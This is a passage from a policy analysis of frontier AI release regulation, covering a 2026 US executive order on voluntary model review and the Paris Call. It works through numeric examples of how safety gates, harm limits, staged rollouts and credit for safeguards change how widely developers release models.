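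The US executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary co-operation. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must develop a classified test of hacking abilities and a framework for reviewing the models that pass its threshold. The law firm Pillsbury says that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.

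Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview two months before the public got Fable, so reviewing the model before partner access would have meant reviewing it before its public gate was ready.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* argues that companies may feel they have to take part, because refusing could damage their reputation and attract national-security scrutiny. The framework was due by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose details. Outsiders therefore can't check whether reviewers consider how many people will use a model.

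Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that month. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the declaration sets no common risk limits. The declaration therefore gives a regulator no basis for refusing a release on the grounds that too many people would use the model.

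### Caps, information and quiet safeguards

Based on the model of a single developer without rivals, one further option may be to combine safety work with a cap on how capable or widely used a system can be. In the earlier example, a cap at the original level would have preserved the full benefit of doubling the safety work. However, society would have given up whatever good the expansion would have done.

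Another option is to tell decision-makers more about the danger. A test that reveals an unexpected ability, or a plain statement of what a gate has not been shown to prevent, can lead a developer to hold back. But a test showing that a model is less dangerous than managers feared may speed up its release.

Funders can also favour safety work that developers will find hard to offset. One example is better protection for a product that already reaches nearly everyone who wants it. Another is protection outside the model, such as fixing weaknesses in widely used software, which also helps against attackers who use a rival's model. Guest and colleagues recommend such measures as a defence against misuse.

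People respond only to protection they know about. In the same example, the improvement reduced the risk only if the developer didn't notice it. A company knows about any gate it built, so making the gate less visible to others wouldn't stop the company from responding to it. Not advertising the gate might keep customers more alert, but hiding it from outside testers would prevent anyone else from discovering that it was weak.

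A regulator can get a similar effect openly by giving a gate less credit than its test results suggest. Doubling the safety work in the example raised S from 2 to 4. If the rules credited only half of that improvement, the developer would have to act as if S were 3 and would choose C = 2. The risk would then be 1 − exp(−2/4), or 39 per cent, the same as before the improvement. With these numbers, the risk would fall only if the regulator credited less than half of the improvement. The safety margin in the European Commission's code is a rule of this kind, but companies choose its size.

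### Objections

Rules like these might discourage companies from building gates. A rule that applied only to gated models certainly would, because a company could avoid it by leaving the gate out. But a limit on total risk applies to every model and rewards a good gate. With a limit of $40 million, the gate in the example lets the developer serve 1.25 million people instead of 500,000.

But that reward is a form of compensation. If the developer would have served 500,000 people without the gate and now uses the whole limit, harm is $40 million in both cases and the offset share is 1. The regulator could prevent this by cutting the limit to $16 million once the gate existed, but then the developer could still serve only 500,000 people and would gain nothing from building the gate. A limit of $30 million would divide the benefit, letting the developer serve 937,500 people while harm fell by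 a quarter. The offset share would be 0.58. The objection is right about rules that take away the whole reward, but a regulator can let companies keep enough of it to make gates worth building.

A second objection is that delay withholds benefits. Suppose each user of the gated model gains $50 a year, $18 more than the expected harm per user. If the developer limits the release to 200,000 users for the first three months, the other 1.8 million lose $8.1 million of net benefit. But hacking might cause three times as much harm as expected, and each user would then add $22 of net harm a year. Over three months, an immediate full release would do $11 million of net harm, and the smaller release would do $1.1 million.

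Suppose three months is long enough to discover the error. If the developer can then withdraw the model, the small first stage is worthwhile only if the chance of such an error is above 45 per cent. If the developer had published the weights and the harm continued for two years, that threshold would fall to about 9 per cent. Delay is therefore much easier to justify before an irreversible release than before one the developer can undo.

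Delay can also leave defenders without tools they need. Giving them access first reduces this harm, but only for those with the staff and skills to use the model. A hospital with no security team may get little from early access unless a supplier uses the model on its behalf. Rules should also have a review date, so that regulators can remove checks that are no longer worthwhile, as the FDA did with clozapine.

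The third objection is that rivals without gates will gain customers. Within one market, a regulator can address this by applying the same limit to every advanced model, so that a rival without a gate would be allowed fewer users. The chairs who drafted the European Commission's code expected its rules for the most advanced models to cover about 5 to 15 companies, so the limit need not apply to thousands of firms.

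This answer doesn't work for models that people can download from outside the market. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative can push people towards systems that nobody monitors. In a Gartner survey he cites, 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. The survey shows that people get around restrictions, but not that restrictions increase total harm. Gomes expects subsidised access to monitored systems to keep more use visible to auditors, although people determined to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere.

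Regulators could also relax a limit when rivals already offer the same dangerous ability, but standards could then erode from one release to the next. SB 53 partly prevents this by letting a company disregard the danger from information only if it is publicly available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

### Two sets of rules for one model

Suppose a regulator allows general release whenever an independent test shows that a gate removes at least 90 per cent of the harm in a model's most dangerous field. The hypothetical model passes because its gate removes 96 per cent of the harm from biological misuse. The developer can sell it to all 2 million people, and the expected harm is $64 million a year.

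A second regulator limits total harm to $40 million, gives credit only in the field tested, requires one analyst for every 20,000 users, and starts with a stage of 200,000 users. It would refuse the release to 2 million people. The developer has 40 analysts, so it could expand to 800,000 users if the first stage went well.

To reach 2 million users, the developer could add a hacking classifier that removes 80 per cent of that harm and hire 60 more analysts. Harm would fall to $16 per user, or $32 million in total, and the second regulator could permit the full release. But if customers trusted the two gates so much that ordinary mistakes cost $15 per user instead of $10, the total would rise to $42 million and exceed the limit. The regulator would need to measure how carefully customers check the model's work during the early stages before allowing the last increase in users.
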